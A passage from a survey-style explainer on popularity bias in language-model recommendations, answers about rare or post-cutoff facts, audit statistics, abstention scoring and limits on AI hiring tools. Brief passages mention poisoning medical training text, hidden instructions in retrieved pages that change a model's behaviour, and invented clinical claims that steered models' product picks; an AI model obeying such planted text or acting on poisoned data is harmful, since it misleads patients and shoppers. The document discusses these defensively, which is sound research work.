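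| Recommender | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 | 32 | 22 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| Most accurate collaborative filter | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| Always the most popular items | 138 | 348 | 182 |

ChatGPT-4's choices were less popular than the collaborative filter's in music and about as popular in books and films. But it recommended only 1,004 different books across all users, compared with the filter's 1,888. The table measures popularity among each dataset's users, not on the web, so it could miss a preference for books that web pages often mention. Other results conflict. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which language models had less popularity bias than older recommenders, while Li, Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned on users' histories made the bias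 worse.

### Exposure and judgements of fame

Language models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in their training text, and their judgements of how famous something is may also depend on how often it appears. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on OLMo 3, whose training text is public. They drew random Wikidata entries of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) and counted how often each name and its aliases appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of that text. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in all.

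The team then showed the models two entities at a time and asked which was more popular. They repeated each question three times, took the majority answer and combined the results into one ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This method gives every entity i a score s(i), chosen so that the probability of i beating j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i)))

They compared this ranking with the ranking by exposure using Spearman's correlation. If no two entities tie, it is

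ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of entities and d is the difference between an entity's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose exposure ranks four cities 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. Two cities are off by one place, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Only the order counts, so the size of the gap between first and second place has no effect.

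| Correlation with exposure | All entities | Rare | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judgements, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Pairwise judgements, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

The figures for all entities overstate the agreement with exposure because the sample leaves out entities between the rare and popular groups. A ranking would score 0.75 if it placed all 200 popular entities above all 200 rare ones, even if it ordered each group at random. The figures within each group are more informative, and for rare entities the larger model's agreement with exposure is fairly weak.

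Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their results do not test this directly, because the last row compares page views with exposure and no row compares the models with page views. If two rankings have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

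Given correlations of 0.795 and 0.755, the larger model's correlation with page views could be anywhere from about 0.20 to almost 1, so the model could agree with page views either less or more than it agrees with exposure.

The table indirectly supports the conclusion. If the model's judgements reflected only the fame that page views measure, they should agree with exposure no better than page views do, but they agree better for both rare and popular entities. However, page views measure fame imperfectly. Actual fame could affect both how often people write about something and how a model judges it, and only changing the training text could separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. The model also judged which entity was more popular, not which to recommend, and a model can represent a brand as famous without favouring it.

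### Popular wrong answers

A preference for famous names is easier to recognise as a mistake when a question has a right answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) took thousands of multiple-choice questions and made six versions of each. Five versions differed only in how popular the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. The sixth made "None of the above" the right answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

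| Wrong options | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 44.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 45.5 | 42.0 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 44.9 | 41.8 | 67.3 | 64.6 |

When all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, correctness had an average correlation of −0.86 with the popularity of the chosen option across 22 open models. This is partly a result of the design, since any mistake in this version means choosing a more popular option. The design also partly explains another finding: when models got a question wrong that they had answered correctly without options, they chose a more popular name 99.8% of the time.

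Accuracy is a fairer measure. It hardly changed in the two small open models, but Claude and Gemini scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were all more popular, compared with when they were all less popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide a bias in the smaller models. In another version, with one very popular wrong option and two of medium popularity, four open models scored 3 to 6 points lower than with random options.

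When "None of the above" was correct, the models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time. The other two names shared the remaining 55%, an average of 27.5% each, so the most popular name was chosen only slightly more often. The models seem to fail mainly because they tend to choose a name even when none is correct.

The team's correction, PopDebias, lowers the probability of popular options after the model has answered:

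q(i) ∝ p(i) × [1 − b × Pop(i) / Pop(max)]

Here p(i) is the language model's probability for option i, Pop(i) is the option's popularity and Pop(max) is the popularity of the most popular option. The number b sets the strength of the correction. A small regression model, trained on questions with known answers, estimates b for each question from features such as the language model's confidence. A further step lowers the language model's confidence without changing which option ranks first. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to Marguerite of Valois, with a popularity of 1, and 0.4 to the right answer, Marie de' Medici, with a popularity of 0.356. If b is 0.5, the two values become 0.25 and 0.33 before rescaling, so the right answer ranks first.

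When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, PopDebias raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 27.6 points. Almost any push towards obscure names would help in this version. The reverse version is a tougher test of the method because the same push could lower accuracy there, but accuracy still rose by 2.2 points. Warning models about the bias or asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy by at most 4 points on the harder questions. A shop that wanted to use PopDebias would have to decide what counts as a right answer before it could fit b.

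### When popularity is a fair signal

Popularity is often evidence of quality. A restaurant with thousands of regular customers has a record that a new one lacks, and a recommender that ignored this would sometimes send people to worse places. Researchers can separate the effects of popularity and quality by changing one while holding the other fixed.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested whether language models favour well-known brands, mainly in skincare. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Chu and Hou then compared a real brand with one invented rival and improved the rival's details. They estimated that an advantage of 0.075 stars was enough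 for the models to recommend the rival half the time. When the rival was clearly better, the models recommended it about 97% of the time.

The famous name therefore worked mostly as a tie-breaker. Across all the conditions, product details explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, position in the list 6.5% and the brand 1.2%. These shares depend on how much Chu and Hou chose to vary the details. If a user asks for the best moisturiser without giving ratings or prices, a model without retrieval has to rely on its stored knowledge. The models also differed. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude.

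Breaking every tie in favour of the known brand may be rational, since a buyer may have good reason to distrust an unfamiliar name. But the tie-breaker is easy to exploit. When the researchers kept the product details identical but added invented clinical evidence to one unknown brand's description, that brand won 73% of the time.

A recommendation can also be popular because the user likes popular things. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, point out that researchers use "popularity bias" for three different things: recommending items that are popular on average, concentrating recommendations on a few items, and recommending items more popular than those the user normally chooses. An existing measure of the last is popularity lift:

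lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

A listener whose songs average 10,000 plays and whose recommendations average 15,000 has a lift of 0.5. A fan of chart hits who is recommended equally popular songs has a lift of zero. Averages can mislead, because someone who likes both hits and obscure songs would also have a lift of about zero if the system recommended only moderately popular ones. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of popularity in a user's history with that in the recommendations. Without retraining the recommender, they correct the bias by shifting its internal vectors along a direction that corresponds to popularity, by an amount that depends on the user. A user's history may reflect what earlier systems recommended, so the comparison may understate the bias.

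Li, Zhang and colleagues propose instead changing the parameters of models fine-tuned on users' histories. Their method uses influence functions to estimate which training examples contribute most to a chosen bias, then approximately removes those examples' effect in one step.

### Recommendations that change with the user's words

When little else distinguishes the options, the user's wording can determine which one is recommended. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*. They fine-tuned BERT on restaurant reviews from seven North American cities and asked it for restaurants in sentences that differed only in a name, relationship or place. Of the recommendations at the lowest price level, 69% were for sentences with a name associated with Black people and 31% for sentences with a name associated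 with white people. Mentioning a mosque led to cheaper restaurants on average than mentioning a synagogue, and mentioning "my brother and his boyfriend" made gay bars more likely to be recommended. The results at the highest price level varied from city to city, which suggests that the bias came from the reviews as well as from BERT's pretraining.

The dialect or language of a question can change what newer models recommend. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They put 30 questions in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English, with new lists each time. Llama 3.1 70B named an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English,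 and 3.78 more when it was in Indian English. OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed no clear pattern, and the larger one had no significant differences between dialects.

Some people who mix Hindi and English probably do want Indian food more often than other users, so the shift may sometimes help. It is still a guess based on how the user writes, because the questions did not specify a cuisine. The models also received only restaurant names. The skincare results suggest that including ratings and prices would reduce such guessing, but Venkateswaran and colleagues did not test this.

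### How a small lead can grow

Popularity becomes a worse signal of quality if recommendations themselves create it. Suppose two face creams, A and B, are equally good, but A has 60% of the mentions in a model's training text and B has 40%. Let m be A's share of the mentions, and let the system recommend A with probability

r = m^k / [m^k + (1 − m)^k]

The number k measures how strongly the system favours the leader. If k is 1, it recommends A 60% of the time. If k is 1.5, it recommends A 65% of the time. Suppose people then write only about the cream that the system recommended to them, and the next model learns only from what they write. A's share of the mentions changes as follows:

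| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| k = 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 89% | 96% |

Retraining alone preserves cream A's lead on average, but the lead grows if the system recommends A more often than its share of mentions in the training text. A system that always names the more likely cream would give A every mention after one round.

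The example assumes that old text disappears, no new products arrive, k stays the same and nobody finds a cream in any other way. The last assumption matters most. Suppose only a fraction f of new mentions follow recommendations, and the rest divide evenly because the creams are equally good:

next m = f × r + (1 − f)/2

While the lead is small, each round multiplies it by about f × k. If k is 1.5, any lead eventually disappears when f, the share of mentions that follow the system, is two-thirds or less. If f is 80%, A's share rises from 60% to about 84% and stays there.

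A low temperature can push k above 1, and Han and colleagues describe how attention might too. In their simplified recommender, the total attention on an item in a user's history is proportional to n × e^z, where n is the number of times the item appears and z is a learned score. If A appears six times and B four times, equal scores give a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If training has given A a score 0.2 higher, the ratio rises to 1.5 × e^0.2, or 1.83 to 1, which is again about 65% for A. Han and colleagues prove that frequent items can gain such an advantage, but only for a single attention component with a simplified loss, and they assume that later training does not undo it. That assumption may not hold, because the full training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data.

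In deployed systems, the evidence is better for the first step of the loop than for the whole loop. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that coding models disproportionately chose Python and JavaScript, even for tasks well suited to Go or Rust. If developers accept these suggestions, more Python and JavaScript code will appear online for later models to learn from. The study argues that this happens but did not track the use of these languages over time.

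In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 questions about products and services to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity in February 2026 and again in September, and recorded how often each of 50 brands appeared. The brands' ranking barely changed between the two rounds (Spearman correlation 0.994). Żatuchin, who also works for Rankfor.AI, a vendor in this field, does not identify a cause.

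This stability is not evidence against a loop. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the brands, so a lead that grew from 60/40 to 90/10 would not lower it. The study also requested the same model versions both times, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini answered without searching the web, so text written in between probably could not have affected their answers. A direct test would measure how often people mention products before and after a model starts recommending them, and compare the change with that for equally good products it does not recommend.

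## How to check answers that go beyond the training data

A shortage of training text can skew factual answers as well as recommendations. A model extrapolates when it answers a question about an entity, group, language, date or combination that its training data barely cover. The table gives an example of each, with the better-covered cases likely to shape the answer.

| Type | Question | Cases likely to shape the answer |
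|---|---|---|
| Rare entity | Where was a little-known Brazilian footballer born? | Better-known Brazilian footballers |
| Small group | What are the early signs of a disease in a population that few studies include? | The patients in most studies |
| Other language | How do I vote by post in Utah? (asked in Spanish) | Utah's rules in English, or other places' rules in Spanish |
| Later date | Where is a company's head office, if it moved after the corpus ended? | Its old address |
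| New combination | Is it safe to take two drugs that few patients take together? | Each drug on its own |

### Why the model gives the typical answer

A training update for one context also changes the predictions for similar contexts, so a model can produce a birthplace even for a footballer whom its corpus hardly mentions. A simplified formula shows where that birthplace comes from:

p(a) = [n × q(a) + k × r(a)] / (n + k)

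Here n is the number of training sentences that state the fact in question, q(a) is the share of them that give answer a, and r(a) is the share of similar cases in which a is the answer. The number k measures how much weight the similar cases carry.

Suppose a corpus states twice that a footballer was born in Belém. Among similar footballers, 30% were born in São Paulo and 2% in Belém. If k is 20, the model gives São Paulo a probability of 6/22, or 27%, and Belém 2.4/22, or 11%. With 200 sentences instead of two, Belém gets 91% and São Paulo 3%. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes such errors as the suppression of distinctive words. Sentences about footballers' birthplaces differ mainly in the name, and the model can answer from the more common sentences as if the name were missing.

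A model can give a high probability to an answer that became outdated after the corpus ended. Suppose a company moved from Denver to Austin after that date. No training sentence gives the new address, so n is zero and p(a) equals r(a). The most similar cases are 500 older pages about the company, all of which name Denver, so the model gives Denver a probability close to 1. A system could detect the footballer's wrong birthplace by its low probability, but the same check would miss the old address because its probability is as high as that of a well-known fact.

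### Estimating coverage

If the training corpus is open, an auditor can count how often it mentions the subject of a question. Mozafari and colleagues did this for OLMo 3 by building a searchable index of its 27 terabytes of text, which took 16 computing nodes seven days. They listed each entity's names and used GPT-4.1 to reject ambiguous ones, such as "us" for the United States, which would have matched millions of ordinary sentences. For a factual question, a better measure is the number of documents in the question's language that mention both the subject and the correct answer. Because recall rises roughly with the logarithm of exposure, the counts are easiest to use in bands such as 1–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000.

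For a closed model, the auditor needs a proxy for exposure, such as counts from an open web corpus or Wikipedia page views. The proxy should use only data from before the model's training cutoff, because the training data doesn't reflect later fame. Page views are little help in ranking obscure entities. In the OLMo 3 study, their correlation with exposure was 0.003 among rare people and −0.022 among rare places. Asking the larger OLMo model to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 worked a little better, with an average correlation of 0.243 for rare entities.

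A low count is a reason to test an answer, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed four million responses from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. The models often failed to recall stored facts, especially when the fact was rare or the question reversed the fact's usual direction. Reasoning before answering helped them recall a substantial share of the facts they had missed. A tester who gets a wrong answer should therefore rephrase the question and ask it again with reasoning switched on before concluding that the fact is missing.

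### Accuracy by exposure and group

An average can hide a group for which the model performs badly. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. Fifty of the questions concern a small group, and the model gets only 30 of those right:

| | Questions | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 30 | 96.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

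The small group accounts for 5% of the questions and 40% of the errors. Even if the model became as accurate for this group as for everyone else, average accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points.

Fifty questions are too few to measure the group's accuracy well, since the 95% confidence interval around 60% extends almost 14 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 370 questions. A random sample would need about 7,400 questions to include that many, so it takes less work to collect extra questions about the group and report its result separately. The auditor should also compare groups within the same band of exposure. Otherwise a gap may arise only because one group's questions are about rarer subjects.

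Differences in exposure during training can produce gaps this large on their own. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, and used Wikipedia page views to separate common facts from rare ones. GPT-5 mini got 40% of the most popular third wrong and 70% of the least popular third. Its overall error rate of about 55% therefore overstates its errors on common facts and understates them on rare ones.

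### Changing one attribute

To test whether a name, dialect or other attribute changes the answer, an auditor can compare otherwise identical prompts, as in the studies of ChatGPT users' names and of emergency patients. The number of prompts determines how small a difference the test can detect. With n prompts per group and rates close to p, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

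√[2p(1 − p) / n]

For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark in 80% of tests (the test's power), the true difference d has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points near 50% takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570, prompts per group. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many. With 30 prompts per group, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more.

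The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both groups receive the same prompts, the auditor can compare the answers in pairs, which often takes fewer. Suppose the two versions lead to different decisions in 20% of pairs. The required number is then

n = 7.85 × (0.20 − d²) / d²

or about 620 pairs for a 5-point difference. Running one prompt many times gives a better estimate for that prompt but says little about others, so repeated runs cannot replace varied prompts. Testing many attributes also raises the requirement. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even if the model treats everyone alike, and the usual correction for this raises 1,570 prompts to about 2,990.

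A significant difference still needs interpretation, because some attributes should change the answer. A doctor has good reason to treat a pregnant patient differently. The comparison also misses any error that affects both versions equally, such as recommending the same outdated dose for men and women.

### Comparing the answer with an outside source

Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in training text and built a system to check the resulting answers. The system uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are knowledge bases whose triples link drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. According to Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), it compares the statements in an answer with the graph and marks as potential misinformation any it cannot verify. NYU Langone, where the research took place, says the system works with any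 model and runs on consumer hardware.

In a test on 1,000 passages, it caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines this detection rate, or recall, with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The two figures therefore determine the precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / 0.981 ≈ 0.80

About one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion could be much higher in ordinary use, where harmful passages are rarer. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a set of 1,000 passages with only 10 harmful ones, it would then catch nine of the 10 and raise more than 220 false alarms.

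Some false alarms come from gaps in the graph, because the system can't distinguish a true statement with no matching triple from an invented one. This probably affects rare diseases and new treatments most, and models also most need checking on these subjects. An outdated triple does more harm than a missing one, because it leads the system to accept the old answer and flag the correct one. A simple triple also can't record a condition such as "only in adults over 65".

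A web search covers more subjects, but it adds a risk if a model reads the results. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that a retrieved page or clinical note can contain hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour. It recommends checks against biomedical knowledge bases as one of several layers of protection.

### When declining to answer pays

If no outside source covers the question, the system can still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues, whose work *Nature* published as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), propose a scoring rule for this. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold stated in the instructions. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

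c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence, c, exceeds the threshold, t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. With t at 0.75, an answer with 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.6, and one with 80% confidence has 0.2.

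Ordinary benchmarks in effect set the threshold at zero, so any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. They propose adding explicit thresholds to these established tests, since a separate test of hallucination would have little influence on developers who compete on the others. An auditor can then compare a model's errors at several thresholds to see whether it becomes more cautious as the threshold rises.

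Current models follow such rules poorly. In one experiment, Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would gain 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and lose 1 for an error. Under this scoring, it should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves the threshold to 99.4%, but the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered this share to 28.5%, although the model should then have abstained every time to maximize its score.

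Their full prompt worked better. It combined the original payoffs with a request to state confidence and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Zong and colleagues also required a best guess after each "I don't know", which showed that the model had withheld 64% of its errors and 19% of its correct answers. A program that ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the same number did slightly better, with 32% wrong, so operators need not let the model decide which questions to answer.

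### Whether confidence is reliable for rare facts

A threshold works as intended only if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over bands of confidence, where n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total number of answers. In the PopQA test, when the prompt offered no reward for abstaining, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.08 on common facts and 0.22 on rare ones. GPT-4o mini's was 0.31 on common facts and 0.58 on rare ones.

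Other tests also show that confidence falls too little as questions become harder or subjects rarer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with accuracy overall, but that models were more overconfident on harder tasks. In the multiple-choice experiment by Abdallah and colleagues, models' confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The experiment used famous wrong options, which exaggerated the fall in accuracy, but well-calibrated confidence would have fallen too.

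Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful if it ranks answers correctly. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to all its right answers and 85% to all its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 90% separates the two perfectly. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found something similar in the diagnosis of rare diseases. A 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. But in random pairs of one right and one wrong answer about the rarest diseases, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 90% of the time. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the figure was 57%, close to chance.

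How confidence is measured matters too. When the study used the larger model's average token probability instead of its stated confidence, the figure for the rarest diseases was 36%, so a threshold would have favoured wrong answers. Even ranking answers well by confidence helps little if few of them are right. When each system answered only the 10% of rarest-disease cases it was most confident about, a system that searched for candidate diseases first was right 74% to 83% of the time, compared with 2% to 18% for the language models alone.

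In product recommendation, models' stated confidence was almost useless for detecting products that don't exist. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, when the user's target product was unpopular, this share fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude, but average confidence barely changed. Across 48 tests, withholding low-confidence recommendations reduced the share of non-existent products by at most 1.65 percentage points, and it increased that share in 18 of the tests.

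Confident wording is also a less reliable sign of accuracy in some languages than in others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models on the same exam questions in different languages. When GPT-4o worded its answer confidently, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Users who rely on a confident tone would therefore make more mistakes in Mandarin. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people often consult a model on specialised subjects because they cannot check the answer themselves.

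### Whether abstention widens gaps between groups

Confidence can be informative for a large group and uninformative for a small one. In that case, a single threshold improves answers mainly for the large group. Take the earlier model with 95% accuracy, and suppose it withholds its least confident answers:

| | Everyone else | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before abstention | 950 | 50 |
| Accuracy before | 96.8% | 60% |
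| Withheld answers | 100 | 20 |
| Errors among them | 25 | 8 |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 99.4% | 60% |
| Share of questions answered | 89% | 60% |

The accuracy gap grows from 36.8 to 39.4 points, and the small group also gets fewer answers. If just five of its 20 withheld answers had been errors, the accuracy of its remaining answers would have fallen to 50%.

Both effects occur in real systems. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier findings that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, and can even reduce accuracy for groups that already have the worst results. Much of this research concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, but *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. It found that using one threshold for all groups made the models answer more often for some groups than for others.

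The results for language models and rare facts are mixed. Compared with a prompt that offered no reward for abstaining, the full prompt by Zong and colleagues lowered GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers it gave by 11 percentage points for common facts and 12 for rare ones. But the share of correct answers it kept also fell, by 14 points for common facts and 18 for rare ones, so people asking about rare subjects lost more useful answers. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, keeping 81% of its correct answers on common facts and 85% on rare ones.

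Developers can set a separate threshold for each group so that no group's error rate exceeds a chosen limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a method and tests it with a limit of 10%. Groups for which the model makes more errors then receive fewer answers, which may itself be worse service. The study therefore recommends monitoring the share of questions answered in each group as well as the error rate.

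## When deployment should be limited, and the objections

Abstention limits which questions a system answers. An operator can also limit who may use the system and which decisions it may affect, or keep it out of use altogether. The argument for such limits runs as follows:

1. Some defects do not show in any single answer.
2. One model serves many users, so its errors repeat.
3. The people whom the training data cover least may bear most of the harm.
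4. Some harms cannot be undone.
5. Operators should therefore limit a system's use where the stakes are high and it has not passed the relevant checks.

Hiring provides clear evidence that single answers can hide a defect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, asking whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often, but it gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. Where the answers differed, it favored the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, so even one of these pairs could suggest the opposite bias.

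When employers share a model, its errors can fall repeatedly on the same applicants. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same applicant is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use one model and it always reaches the same decision, the chance is 30%. The average number of wrongful rejections per applicant is 1.5 in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on fewer people. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that an applicant is suing Workday, which sells screening software to employers, and alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs. Most real cases lie between the two extremes because employers use different models, prompts and job descriptions. An advantage of sharing a model is that its developer can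 correct a fault for every employer at once.

Evidence is mixed on whether groups poorly covered in training text fare worst. Models answer less accurately in African American Language, and their answers about voting are less complete in Spanish. But none of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names even after a correction for the number of models tested. Operators therefore have to measure which group a system disadvantages, because they cannot infer it from the training data.

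Whether a harm can be undone depends mostly on what the model is used for. A shopper can return a face cream, but a patient may not recover from a missed diagnosis. It also depends on whether anyone notices the harm, since a rejected applicant who never learns the reason doesn't know what to appeal.

These premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because limits have drawbacks too. The argument also requires that the alternative, usually a decision by a person, does less harm than the system would.

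### From misuse to training data

The case for limiting deployment became prominent with GPT-2, when it rested mainly on the risk of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months later. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media. It treated bias as a subject for research during the delay, publishing sample outputs for others to examine and working with a University of Oregon team that was developing bias tests. OpenAI found little evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay helped or that the danger was smaller than it had feared. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that withholding a model does not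 stop people who can build a copy.

Two papers from 2021 gave more weight to unintended harm. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that huge web corpora overrepresent dominant views, and that developers should collect only as much text as they can document. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, listed 21 risks, including discrimination, false information and worse performance for some groups. Both papers drew mainly on existing research, so they identified what to test but did not measure how often the harms occurred.

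### Degrees of limitation

A limit need not be a ban. The table lists five kinds, which operators can combine.

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded use | A developer's terms forbid customers to reject job applicants by model alone | The developer may not see what customers do |
| Human decision with model advice | Recruiters choose whom to contact after seeing a model's list | Reviewers may copy the advice |
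| Restricted users | OpenAI gave research partners access to GPT-2 under a legal agreement | Selected users may not resemble the public |
| Staged release | OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months | Another developer may release a similar model first |
| Withdrawal | Amazon discontinued a hiring model | It comes too late for people already affected |

The Amazon model learned from mostly male hiring records, and *Invisible Filters* (2025) reports that the model marked down résumés containing terms like "women's chess club".

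A limit on deployment should apply to the whole system, including the prompt and the form of the answer. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias from names. But numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker candidates better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and when a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. Passing an audit for scoring résumés one at a time therefore doesn't qualify a system to rank them.

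Audits also go out of date when a model changes. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested recruitment models on 572 English résumés and found small biases, particularly when names were the only cue. It supports using one of these models for large-scale screening, but only with human oversight and fairness audits. It recommends testing with real applicants' data and repeating the tests after every model update.

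### Whether human reviewers catch biased advice

Many employers rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. In a survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they rejected applicants only after human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had résumés of similar quality, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

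| Simulated AI advice | Probability of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other candidates | 25% |
| Always favours the other candidates | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real encoders, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even those who rated the advice as poor partly followed it. When the advice always favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, their probability of choosing more white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points.

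The setting may exaggerate the effect. The participants worked online under time pressure, and because the four main candidates were about equally qualified, they could follow the advice without lowering the quality of their choice. They did not correct biased advice when choosing between similar candidates, but this does not show that they would have accepted a worse one.

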